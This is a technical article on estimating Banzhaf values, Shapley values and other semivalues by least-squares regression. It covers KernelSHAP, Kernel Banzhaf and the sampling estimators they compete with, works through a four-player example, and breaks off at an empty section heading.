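# Weighted-regression estimation of Banzhaf values, semivalues and Shapley interaction indices

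## Games, Shapley and Banzhaf values, and the KernelSHAP recipe

The Shapley value, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the outcome of a joint effort among its participants. In machine learning, it has become a standard way to explain a model's output. The participants are the input features, the outcome is one prediction, and a feature's Shapley value is its share of the credit for that prediction. Computing the exact values requires the model's output on every subset of the features. There are $2^n$ subsets of n features, more than a billion when n is 30, so people usually estimate the values instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, one of the most popular estimators. It fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of subsets.

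The Banzhaf value, which goes back to a 1965 article on weighted voting, averages a player's marginal contributions, as the Shapley value does, but with different weights. Both belong to a family of averages known as semivalues, and interaction indices extend the idea to pairs and larger groups of players. All of them pose the same computational problem, so parts of KernelSHAP may carry over. For the Banzhaf value, the regression is even simpler than the original. For other semivalues, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) report in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that earlier regression methods failed to outperform plain random sampling.

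### From a prediction to a game

A game is a function v that assigns a number to every coalition, meaning every subset S of a fixed set N of n players. A trained model's prediction for a single input becomes a game when the input's features are the players. For a model that predicts house prices, the players are the features of one house, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run with blanks in their input, so the absent features take stand-in values, usually a mean or random draws from the training data. With random draws, v(S) is the average output over the draws. The value v(N) is the prediction for the house with all its features, and v(∅) is the model's average prediction when none of them are present.

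KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that its correctness depends on the value function that supplies the regression's targets. Two ways of choosing stand-in values for the features outside a coalition produce two different games, each with its own exact Shapley values, and more sampling will not remove the difference.

In data valuation, the players are training examples rather than features, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Each evaluation of v then requires a full training run. Even when the players are features, it requires at least one pass through the model, so the usual measure of an estimator's computation is its budget, the number of coalitions on which it evaluates v.

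### The pieces of a game

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks i is the change in v when i joins:

$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

For two players there is a corresponding joint effect. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, write it as the contribution of the pair minus the separate contributions of its members, which works out to

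$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

A positive number means that the two players are worth more together than apart. Their example is latitude and longitude, which fix a location only in combination. A negative number is a sign of redundancy. The same alternating sum works for a group T of any size and goes by the name of discrete derivative:

$$\Delta_T(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(S \cup L).$$

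Discrete derivatives depend on the coalition S that is already in place. Setting S to the empty coalition gives the Möbius coefficient of T, written m(T), the part of v that belongs to exactly this group and to none of its subgroups. Adding the coefficients back up recovers the game:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

So a game's Möbius coefficients are an equivalent description of it, and often a much shorter one. Here is a game with four players that will serve as the running example. Its only nonzero coefficients are

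$$m(\{1\}) = -6,\quad m(\{2\}) = -12,\quad m(\{1,2\}) = 36,\quad m(\{1,2,3,4\}) = 60.$$

Player 1 alone lowers the outcome by 6 and player 2 alone lowers it by 12, but together they raise it to −6 − 12 + 36 = 18. Players 3 and 4 make no difference until all four players are present, when the last coefficient is added and v(N) = 78. The discrete derivative of the pair {1,2} is 36 at the empty coalition and 96 at {3,4}, where it also includes the four-player term.

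### Shapley and Banzhaf values

A semivalue scores a player by a weighted average of that player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_{|S|}\,\Delta_i(S), \qquad p_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s} p_s = 1.$$

The two best-known members of the family are

$$p_s^{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}, \qquad p_s^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}.$$

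The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, divided evenly among the coalitions of that size. The Banzhaf value gives all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions the same weight. Since most subsets of a large set contain about half of its members, the Banzhaf value in a large game puts most of its weight on mid-sized coalitions, while the Shapley value also gives substantial weight to nearly empty and nearly full ones.

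Player 1 of the running example has eight marginal contributions.

| Coalition S | v(S) | v(S ∪ {1}) | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| {2} | −12 | 18 | 30 |
| {3} | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| {4} | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| {2,3} | −12 | 18 | 30 |
| {2,4} | −12 | 18 | 30 |
| {3,4} | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| {2,3,4} | −12 | 78 | 90 |

To get the Shapley value, we average the marginal contributions within each coalition size, then take the mean of those averages. The averages for sizes 0 to 3 are −6, 6, 18 and 90, so the Shapley value is 108/4 = 27. The Banzhaf value is the mean of all eight marginal contributions, which is 156/8 = 19.5.

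Both values are quicker to compute from the Möbius coefficients. Formulas in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, by Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, imply that a player's Shapley value is the sum of m(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain the player, and that the Banzhaf value is the sum of $m(T)/2^{|T|-1}$ over the same groups. Player 1's Shapley value is therefore −6 + 36/2 + 60/4 = 27 again, and the Banzhaf value is −6 + 36/2 + 60/8 = 19.5. The other players' values can be computed in the same way.

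| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 27 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 78 |
| Banzhaf value | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 48 |

The Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 78. This property is called efficiency, and Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) note in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that has it. The Banzhaf values add up to 30 less, entirely because of the four-player term. Both rules distribute single-player and pair coefficients in full, but the Banzhaf rule gives each member of a group of four only an eighth of the group's coefficient, so half of the 60 is left undistributed.

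The missing 30 matters to someone who wants to break a predicted price into parts, because the parts need to add up. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, argue that it doesn't matter for data valuation, because tasks like finding mislabeled examples use only the ranking. They also favor Banzhaf values when v is noisy, as it is when each evaluation means training a neural network from a random start. They proved that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest worst-case disturbance of v before any clearly separated pair of players can swap places. In a test with 20 images and five training runs, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86 for Banzhaf values and 0.04 for Shapley values. The theorem concerns adversarial noise and the test is small, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

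### What a semivalue is called

The names are a nuisance. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, studied a class of "probabilistic" values in which, as Marichal and colleagues set out the definition, the weights may differ between players and between coalitions of equal size. A semivalue is then a probabilistic value whose weights depend on size alone. Many machine-learning papers, including that of Witter and colleagues, write "probabilistic value" when they mean the size-only kind. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, do so too, and reserve "semi-value" for a narrower class, whose weights come from a probability distribution μ on the interval [0,1]:

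$$p_s = \int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,d\mu(t).$$

After t is drawn from μ, every other player joins the coalition independently with probability t. A uniform μ gives the Shapley value, and fixing t at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. Other fixed values of t give the weighted Banzhaf values, and a beta distribution for μ gives the Beta Shapley values.

Both usages go back to the same paper. Dubey and colleagues showed that when the set of players is fixed, any nonnegative size weights with the right total define a semivalue. They then considered a single rule that covers every finite game drawn from an infinite pool of players, where the weights for different n must be consistent with each other, which forces the integral form. This form excludes some of the rules allowed for a fixed set of players. For example, with four players, putting all the weight on coalitions of size one would give player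 1 in the running example a score of 6. No distribution μ can generate that rule, because zero weight on the empty coalition requires t to always be 1, while zero weight on coalitions of size three requires t to always be 0. An explanation of one prediction has a fixed set of features, so the broad sense of "semivalue" is more convenient and is the one used from here on.

### The KernelSHAP recipe

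KernelSHAP relies on the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular least-squares fit. Economists had an equivalent result by 1988, and Lundberg and Lee noticed the parallel while preparing their paper. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives the clearest account of the algorithm, which has three steps.

The first step is to write the Shapley values as the solution of a regression over all $2^n$ coalitions. Approximate v by an additive game, in which each player i brings a fixed amount $x_i$ to any coalition, and choose the amounts to solve

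$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{0<|S|<n} \mu(|S|)\Big(v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i\in S} x_i - v(S)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing),$$

with the Shapley kernel as weights:

$$\mu(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

Some papers write the kernel as $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$, which multiplies it by n and leaves the solution unchanged. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, where its denominator is zero. In effect, the fit must be exact at those two points, which gives the fixed intercept v(∅) and the efficiency constraint. Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With ten players, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

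The second step is to sample rows. Each coalition is one row of the regression and requires one evaluation of v. KernelSHAP draws m coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel. Because the sampling already accounts for the weights, the regression on the sampled rows is unweighted. With four players, the kernel is 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for coalitions of sizes one, two and three. There are four, six and four coalitions of those sizes, so the sizes are drawn with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

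The third step is to solve. Write each sampled coalition as a vector z of zeros and ones, let $\hat A$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over the sample, and let $\hat b$ be the average of $z\,(v(z) - v(\varnothing))$. The constrained solution is then

$$\hat x = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right).$$

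Not all implementations handle the constraint this way. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), standard KernelSHAP code includes the empty and full coalitions as ordinary rows with a very large weight, which gives nearly the same result.

The full regression in the running example is small enough to solve by hand. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives the solution in a centered form. Each player starts with an equal share of the total, 78/4 = 19.5. Summing μ(|S|)·v(S) over the coalitions of sizes one to three that include a given player gives 6.75, 2.25, −2.25 and −2.25 for the four players, with a mean of 1.125. The solution adds n/(n−1) = 4/3 times the difference between each player's sum and this mean. Player 1 gets 19.5 + (4/3)(6.75 − 1.125) = 27, and the others get 21, 15 and 15.

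These coefficients give the best additive fit under the kernel, but its predictions can still be far off. For the coalition {1} the fit predicts 27, while the true value is −6, and for {1,2,3} it predicts 63, while the true value is 18. When the regression includes all coalitions, these errors do not matter because the solution is exact regardless. They matter when the regression uses a sample, because different samples then give different coefficients. If the game is exactly additive, the fit has no such errors, and KernelSHAP returns the exact answer as soon as it has enough distinct rows to determine the coefficients.

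Covert and Lee proved that the sampled solution converges to the true Shapley values as m grows. They could not establish that it is unbiased, meaning correct on average at a given m, because $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ come from the same sample and interact. They did prove unbiasedness for a variant that uses the exact matrix A, which can be computed without evaluating v. They still recommend the original because, in 250 repeated runs on a census-income prediction, its bias was negligible and its variance was much lower than the variant's. Their more useful contribution to practice was paired sampling, in which the algorithm evaluates each coalition it draws together with its complement. They proved that this lowers the unbiased variant's variance in games that meet a certain condition, and in experiments it sped up both versions.

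### Two sampling rivals

The obvious alternative to regression is to estimate the average in the definition directly. Plain Monte Carlo draws a collection $\mathcal S_i$ of coalitions without player i from some distribution D and computes

$$\hat\phi_i^{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S_i|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal S_i} \frac{p_{|S|}}{D(S)}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

If D matches the semivalue's weights, the fraction is 1 and the estimate is a simple average of marginal contributions. It is unbiased for every semivalue, and its variance depends on differences of v between neighboring coalitions. Each term takes two evaluations of v but contributes to only one player's score, which is wasteful.

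Maximum sample reuse (MSR), which Wang and Jia introduced for Banzhaf values, avoids the waste. Draw m coalitions uniformly from all $2^n$, and for each player subtract the average of v over the sampled coalitions without the player from the average over those with the player. Every evaluation now counts toward every score. Over all 16 coalitions of the running example, the average of v is 13.5 with player 1 and −6 without, and the difference is the Banzhaf value of 19.5. Witter and colleagues give the version for any semivalue. It uses one sample of m coalitions for all players and weights each value of v, adding it if the coalition includes player i and subtracting it if not:

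$$\frac{1}{m}\Bigg(\sum_{\text{sampled } S \text{ with } i} \frac{p_{|S|-1}}{D(S)}\,v(S)\;-\sum_{\text{sampled } S \text{ without } i} \frac{p_{|S|}}{D(S)}\,v(S)\Bigg).$$

The drawback is that the variance of the general formula now depends on the size of v itself. Adding 1,000 to every value of a game changes no marginal contribution, but if 55 of 100 sampled coalitions include player 1, it raises that player's Banzhaf estimate by 200. A constant shift does not affect Wang and Jia's difference of two averages, but its variance still depends on how much the other players make v vary. In an additive game, each player's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so plain Monte Carlo is exact after one draw per player, while MSR stays noisy.

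With a budget of m evaluations of v, plain Monte Carlo estimates each player's Banzhaf value from m/(2n) marginal contributions, while MSR uses about m/2 coalitions with the player and m/2 without. MSR is therefore more accurate for player i roughly when the variance of v among coalitions with i, plus the variance among coalitions without i, is less than n times the variance of i's marginal contributions. For player 1 of the running example, these quantities are about 754 and 3,951, so MSR is clearly more accurate. The example is unusual, though, because a player's contribution depends so strongly on which other players are present.

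Published comparisons of MSR and plain Monte Carlo have had mixed results. Wang and Jia found that MSR converged much faster on a synthetic data-valuation problem with 10 training points, and their error bounds favor it by a factor of n. Those bounds assume only that v lies between 0 and 1, so they don't reflect how much more accurate plain Monte Carlo becomes when marginal contributions are much smaller than 1, as they often are in feature attribution. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on eight datasets with a budget of 20n, and MSR had the larger median error on every one. The median squared error, relative to the squared length of the true score vector, was 0.037 for MSR and 0.017 for plain Monte Carlo on a diabetes dataset with 8 features, and 0.050 and 0.002 on a health survey with 79. Since MSR was less accurate even with 8 players, the number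 of players cannot fully explain the mixed results, and the kind of game probably matters more.

KernelSHAP largely avoids this trade-off. Like MSR, it uses each sampled row to estimate all n coefficients. But Witter and colleagues attribute its accuracy to how closely an additive function can approximate v, so the part of v that such a function captures adds no noise.

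## Kernel Banzhaf, a least-squares estimator for Banzhaf values

Kernel Banzhaf, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates Banzhaf values the way KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. It evaluates the game on a sample of coalitions and fits an additive function to the results by least squares. Unlike KernelSHAP, it needs no weights or constraint, and the proof that it works is a few lines long.

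### The case for Banzhaf values

The main argument for Banzhaf values, especially in data valuation, is that they resist noise in v. Wang and Jia proved that no other semivalue is more resistant in the worst case. In their theorem, player i is clearly better than player j if there is some τ > 0 such that, for every coalition size, v(S ∪ {i}) exceeds v(S ∪ {j}) by at least τ on average over the coalitions S of that size that contain neither player. All semivalues then rank i above j. A semivalue's resistance to noise is measured by its safety margin, the Euclidean length of the smallest change to the vector of all $2^n$ values of v that can undo such a ranking in the worst case.

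To see why the Banzhaf value has the largest margin, write the gap between two players' scores as

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \big(p_{|S|} + p_{|S|+1}\big)\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

The weights in this sum always add up to 1, so the gap is at least τ. The smallest change to v that closes the gap alters v most where the weights are largest. The Banzhaf value has equal weights, so no term in the sum is more sensitive to changes in v than any other. With 20 players, Wang and Jia's formulas give the Shapley value a margin about 13 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value a margin 512 times that of leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is the semivalue that uses only a player's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others.

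The theorem is about worst-case noise, but the same weights determine the effect of random noise. Suppose each v(S) has an independent error with standard deviation σ. With 20 players, the error in the difference between two players' values is about 0.11σ for exact Shapley values and 0.003σ for exact Banzhaf values, if we evaluate all of the roughly one million coalitions. Most of this theoretical advantage disappears at realistic sample sizes. With 400 sampled coalitions and a fresh evaluation for each draw, the error is about 0.19σ in KernelSHAP and 0.14σ in the corresponding Banzhaf regression.

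The results on practical tasks are positive but more modest than the theorem. Wang and Jia trained networks on 13 datasets, sampling each training example in proportion to its score. Banzhaf scores gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of them, but never beat Shapley scores by more than about 2.4 percentage points. When used to find mislabeled examples, Banzhaf scores did best on only six of the 13 datasets. On the Wind dataset, their F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.36, against 0.57 for Shapley scores. The Banzhaf value is also not always the most robust of the weighted Banzhaf values, because the best w depends on the structure of the noise.

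In feature attribution, v is often deterministic once the stand-in values are fixed, so the noise argument for Banzhaf values is weaker. They are appealing here mostly because they weight every coalition equally and are easy to estimate.

### The regression

Give each of the $2^n$ coalitions a row and each player a column. The entry for coalition S and player i is

$$A_{S,i} = \begin{cases} +\tfrac12 & \text{if } i \in S,\\[2pt] -\tfrac12 & \text{if } i \notin S,\end{cases}$$

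and the target for the row is $b_S = v(S)$. Kernel Banzhaf rests on the fact that the Banzhaf values are the solution of

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big(\sum_{i\in N} A_{S,i}\,x_i - v(S)\Big)^2 .$$

The solution of any such problem is $(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top b$, so we need two products. A diagonal entry of $A^\top A$ is a sum of $2^n$ terms, each equal to 1/4, which makes $2^{n-2}$. An off-diagonal entry, for players i and j, is a sum of terms that equal +1/4 when the coalition contains both players or neither, and −1/4 when it contains exactly one. Half of all coalitions are of each kind, so the sum is zero. Therefore

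$$A^\top A = 2^{n-2} I .$$

The entry of $A^\top b$ for player i is half the sum of v over the coalitions with i, minus half the sum over the coalitions without i. If we pair each coalition without i with the same coalition plus i, this difference becomes half the sum of i's marginal contributions. There are $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions and their mean is the Banzhaf value $\phi_i$, so the entry is $2^{n-2}\phi_i$, and dividing by $2^{n-2}$ gives $\phi_i$.

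In the running example, the values of v sum to 60 over the eight coalitions that include player 3 and to 0 over the eight that do not. Half the difference is 30, and dividing this by $2^{4-2} = 4$ gives 7.5, the Banzhaf value found earlier.

The regression has no intercept, but adding one to the full regression would not change the solution. Each column of A contains as many +1/2s as −1/2s, so it is orthogonal to a column of ones. The intercept would be the average of v, which is 3.75 in the running example. A sample of rows is generally not balanced in this way, so adding an intercept could then change the solution.

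### An older result

The regression formulation behind Kernel Banzhaf dates back to at least 1992, although Liu and colleagues describe it as novel and call Kernel Banzhaf the first regression-based estimator for Banzhaf values. In *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), Hammer and Holzman studied the linear function closest to a given function on $\{0,1\}^n$ in Euclidean distance. Their functions are real-valued, so the setting covers every game, not only the win-or-lose games of voting theory. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, summarize the result that the linear coefficients of this unweighted, unconstrained best approximation are the Banzhaf values.

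Hammer and Holzman's regression has an intercept and codes absence as 0 and presence as 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every column changes only the intercept, which can then be dropped for the reason just given, so the two regressions differ only in their coding. In the 0/1 coding, the intercept is the average of v minus half the sum of the Banzhaf values, according to a formula in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which also gives its own proof of the result. In the running example, the intercept is 3.75 − 24 = −20.25.

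Machine-learning researchers knew about the result before 2024. *Explaining by Removing* credits it to Hammer and Holzman. So do Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) in *Faith-Shap*, where they extend the uniform-weight regression to groups of players under the name Faith-Banzhaf. Witter and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on Kernel Banzhaf, now cite Hammer and Holzman for the formulation too. They also cite earlier attempts at regression for more general semivalues, the first from 2022, so Kernel Banzhaf is the first regression-based estimator only among methods designed specifically for the Banzhaf value. Liu and colleagues contributed a practical algorithm that solves the regression from a small sample, with an error guarantee and thorough tests.

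### The algorithm, and what pairing does

Given a budget of m evaluations, Kernel Banzhaf draws m/2 coalitions uniformly at random, with replacement, and adds the complement of each. It evaluates v on all of them, builds the matrix $\tilde A$ and target vector $\tilde b$ from the sampled rows, and returns the least-squares solution

$$\hat\phi = (\tilde A^\top \tilde A)^{-1}\tilde A^\top \tilde b .$$

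If one evaluation of v takes time T, the total running time is $O(Tm + mn^2)$, where the second term is for the regression. With 241 features and 4,820 evaluations, $mn^2$ is about 280 million arithmetic operations, which is little work for a modern computer. When Liu and colleagues timed the competing estimators, all of them took about the same time, because evaluating v took most of that time.

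Suppose that in the running example, with m = 8, the four sampled pairs each consist of a single player and the other three. The sampled columns are still orthogonal, with $\tilde A^\top\tilde A = 2I$. For player 1, v sums to 24 over the four sampled coalitions that include the player and to −24 over the other four. Half the difference is 24, and dividing by 2 gives an estimate of 12. The estimates for the other players are 6, 0 and 0. All four estimates are 7.5 too low, mainly because the sample lacks the full coalition, where the four-player term appears. A different draw of four pairs could just as easily give estimates that are too high.

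Because coalitions are sampled with replacement, the estimate may not be exact even after $2^n$ draws. A version without replacement is exact once it has sampled every coalition, but Liu and colleagues found that it made almost no difference at smaller budgets.

Pairing each coalition with its complement compensates for the missing intercept. If the row for S is a, the row for its complement is −a, so adding a constant c to every value of v adds ca and −ca to $\tilde A^\top\tilde b$, which cancel. Without pairs, the constant can distort the estimates as badly as it does in the general MSR formula. More generally, any part of v that is equal for a coalition and its complement cancels, so the fit depends only on half the difference between their values.

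The average of $\tilde A^\top\tilde A$ over samples is (m/4)I, and replacing the sampled matrix with this average turns the formula for $\hat\phi$ into the general MSR formula with Banzhaf weights. MSR is therefore related to Kernel Banzhaf in the same way that Covert and Lee's unbiased variant is related to KernelSHAP. Using the sampled matrix introduces some bias, but it corrects for chance correlations between players. If players 1 and 2 appear together too often in the sample, the MSR estimate for each includes part of the other's contribution, while the regression separates them. In an additive game, the paired regression is exact once the sampled rows determine all n coefficients.

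### The guarantee

KernelSHAP has to decide which coalition sizes to sample more heavily. For the Banzhaf regression, uniform sampling is already a principled choice. A standard method for subsampling regressions draws each row in proportion to its leverage score, which measures how much influence the row has on the fit. Here every row has the same score,

$$a_S^\top (A^\top A)^{-1} a_S = \frac{n/4}{2^{n-2}} = \frac{n}{2^n},$$

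so drawing rows uniformly is the same as drawing them by leverage.

Liu and colleagues use this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of

$$m = O\!\left(n\log\frac n\delta + \frac{n}{\delta\epsilon}\right)$$

coalitions gives

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|A\phi - b\|^2}{\|A\phi\|^2}.$$

γ is the squared misfit of the best fit divided by the squared size of the fit. The first term of m is the number of rows needed to keep the sampled columns nearly orthogonal, and the second controls the error that the misfit causes. Because the proof uses Markov's inequality, the second term grows as 1/δ, so for a failure probability of 1% it is 100 times n/ε.

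A larger γ requires a proportionally smaller ε, and therefore a larger sample. Liu and colleagues report a median γ of around 100 on the datasets small enough to compute it. At that value, guaranteeing a relative squared error of 0.01 requires an ε of 1/10,000, or roughly 10,000n evaluations. In their experiments, 20n evaluations often gave smaller errors than that, so the bound is very loose.

One likely reason is that γ includes the average of v in the misfit, although pairing removes that average. In an additive game with v(∅) = 0 where all n players contribute the same amount, Paired Kernel Banzhaf recovers the values exactly, yet γ equals n. In the running example γ is 1.88, but it falls to 0.33 if we count only the misfit that remains after pairing. A large γ is therefore weak evidence that Kernel Banzhaf will do badly. It may mean that v has strong interactions, or only that the model's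 average output is large compared with the features' effects.

Because $\|A\phi\|^2 = 2^{n-2}\|\phi\|^2$, the quantity $\gamma\|\phi\|^2$ in the bound is four times the average squared misfit over all coalitions. Writing the bound in terms of this average makes it easier to compare with the bounds for the sampling methods.

| Estimator | Evaluations, up to a constant factor | Bound on squared error |
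|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | (n²/ε) log(n/δ) | ε × largest v(S)² |
| MSR | (n/ε) log(n/δ) | ε × largest v(S)² |
| Kernel Banzhaf | n log(n/δ) + n/(δε) | 4ε × average squared misfit |

The average squared misfit never exceeds the largest v(S)² and is usually far smaller. In the running example, they are 317 and 6,084. So for a fixed δ, Kernel Banzhaf's guarantee is never much worse than MSR's, and it can be much better when an additive function fits v well. The bound for plain Monte Carlo is again loose when marginal contributions are small.

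### Accuracy in experiments

Liu and colleagues tested Kernel Banzhaf on the same eight datasets as MSR and plain Monte Carlo. The datasets are tabular, with 8 to 241 features, and each method ran 50 times per setting. On the Adult census-income dataset, which has 14 features, 20n evaluations gave these median errors:

| Estimator | Median relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Kernel Banzhaf | 0.0006 |
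| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.0116 |
| MSR | 0.0482 |

Kernel Banzhaf's error was about 19 times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's and 80 times smaller than MSR's. It generally had the lowest error across the datasets, followed by its unpaired version and then plain Monte Carlo. Since the unpaired version came second, most of the gain over the sampling methods comes from the regression.

The main experiments take their true values from tree models, because computing exact Banzhaf values is infeasible for a general model with 241 features but possible for decision trees. Liu and colleagues explained XGBoost models (sums of many small trees) with 100 trees of depth at most four. Each path through such a tree combines at most four features, so these games contain no interactions among more than four players. This probably favors a method whose accuracy depends on an additive fit. As a check, they also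 explained small neural networks on the four datasets with at most 20 features, where they could evaluate every coalition, and Kernel Banzhaf again had the lowest errors. No comparable check exists for neural networks with many features, where it would be most useful.

Later results from Witter and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their Linear MSR method fits a linear model with Kernel Banzhaf, then corrects it with held-out samples. On datasets with at least 30 features and a budget of 40n, its mean relative squared error for Banzhaf values was 0.00015, compared with 0.053 for the sampling estimator from Li and Yu's *One Sample Fits All*. The true values again came from tree models, here random forests.

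Kernel Banzhaf was best at recovering the order of the top 20% of features, especially on the larger datasets, but plain Monte Carlo was better at ranking all of them. Many features in these datasets have Banzhaf values near zero. If a feature never affects the model's output, every marginal contribution that plain Monte Carlo samples is exactly zero, so the feature's estimate is too. The regression gives the same feature a small random score, which can rank it above features that have a slight effect.

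Liu and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to every evaluation of v. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels, but as the noise grew, its unpaired version and MSR caught up with it, while plain Monte Carlo did worst. A short calculation explains this pattern. Independent noise with variance σ² adds about 4σ²/m to the variance of each estimated score in both versions of Kernel Banzhaf and in MSR, but n times as much in plain Monte Carlo, which splits its budget over n separate estimates. Once noise dominates, accuracy depends on how many evaluations contribute to each score, and a better additive fit no longer helps. The ordering was similar when they added noise only to coalitions containing one particular feature, even when they picked the feature that each method had estimated worst.

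## Why other semivalues are harder to get from a regression

KernelSHAP depends on Shapley values having a known total, and Kernel Banzhaf depends on the regressors for Banzhaf values being uncorrelated. Most other semivalues have neither property, but the weighted Banzhaf values still have uncorrelated regressors.

### Weighted Banzhaf values

Draw coalitions by including each player independently with probability w, and fit an additive function with an intercept by least squares. Let $x_i$ be 1 if player i is present and 0 if not. The columns are uncorrelated, so each slope is the same as in a regression on that player alone:

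$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, v)}{w(1-w)} = \mathbb E[v(S)\mid i\in S]-\mathbb E[v(S)\mid i\notin S] = \mathbb E[\Delta_i(S')],$$

where S′ contains each of the other players independently with probability w. The last step works because i's presence carries no information about the others. The right-hand side is the weighted Banzhaf value. Marichal and Mathonet study a more general version in which each player has a separate probability. With a common w, their formula gives player i the sum of $m(T)\,w^{|T|-1}$ over all groups T that contain i.

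In the running example, player 1 gets −6 + 36w + 60w³. This is 19.5 at w = 1/2, and its average over w from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, 27. The Beta Shapley value Beta(α, β) averages over w with density proportional to $w^{\beta-1}(1-w)^{\alpha-1}$, in Li and Yu's notation from *One Sample Fits All*. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, and Beta(4,1) favors small coalitions.

| Semivalue | Player 1 | Player 2 | Players 3 and 4, each |
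|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 1/4 | 3.9 | −2.1 | 0.9 |
| Banzhaf, w = 1/2 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 3/4 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 25.3 |
| Beta(4,1) | 2.9 | −3.1 | 1.7 |
| Beta(2,2) | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Shapley, Beta(1,1) | 27 | 21 | 15 |

The choice of semivalue can change the players' ranking as well as their scores. Player 2 ranks above players 3 and 4 in most rows but ranks last when small coalitions get most of the weight.

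### What goes wrong with a mixture

Since a Beta Shapley value is an average of weighted Banzhaf values, one could try to estimate it by drawing a new w for each coalition and running the same regression. If w is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, the semivalue defined by this mixture is the average of the table's rows for those two values of w, which gives 25.1, 19.1, 13.1 and 13.1 for the four players.

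Players no longer join the coalition independently. If player 1 is in the coalition, w was probably 3/4, so the other players are probably there too. The correlation between any two players' presence is 1/4. A simple difference of means therefore credits player 1 with some of the others' effects and gives 32.7 instead of 25.1. Wang and Jia showed that a difference of means under one sampling distribution works only when the ratio $p_{s+1}/p_s$ is the same for every size s, which rules out every Beta Shapley value.

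Regression is meant to correct for correlated columns, but here it does so only partly. When fitted to all 16 coalitions with the mixture's probabilities as weights, it gives scores of 23.0, 17.0, 11.0 and 11.0. The differences between players are correct, but every score is 2.1 too low.

A second problem is that the regression gives more influence to values of w with a larger $w(1-w)$, the variance of a player's presence. If w is uniform, the slopes in the running example are 24, 18, 12 and 12, which are the Beta(2,2) values instead of the Shapley values. Changing the weights can fix this, but the error in the overall level is harder to remove.

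The level is hard to recover because it depends on the sum of the scores. Adding up the definition over all players gives

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N}\big(|S|\,p_{|S|-1}-(n-|S|)\,p_{|S|}\big)\,v(S), \qquad p_{-1}=p_n=0.$$

For the Shapley value, the two terms in the bracket cancel at every coalition size except 0 and n, so two evaluations of v give the exact total. For any other semivalue, the total also depends on coalitions of intermediate sizes, so it has to be estimated, which adds error. Witter and colleagues consider this error a key obstacle for regression methods.

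### Least square values and the missing constant

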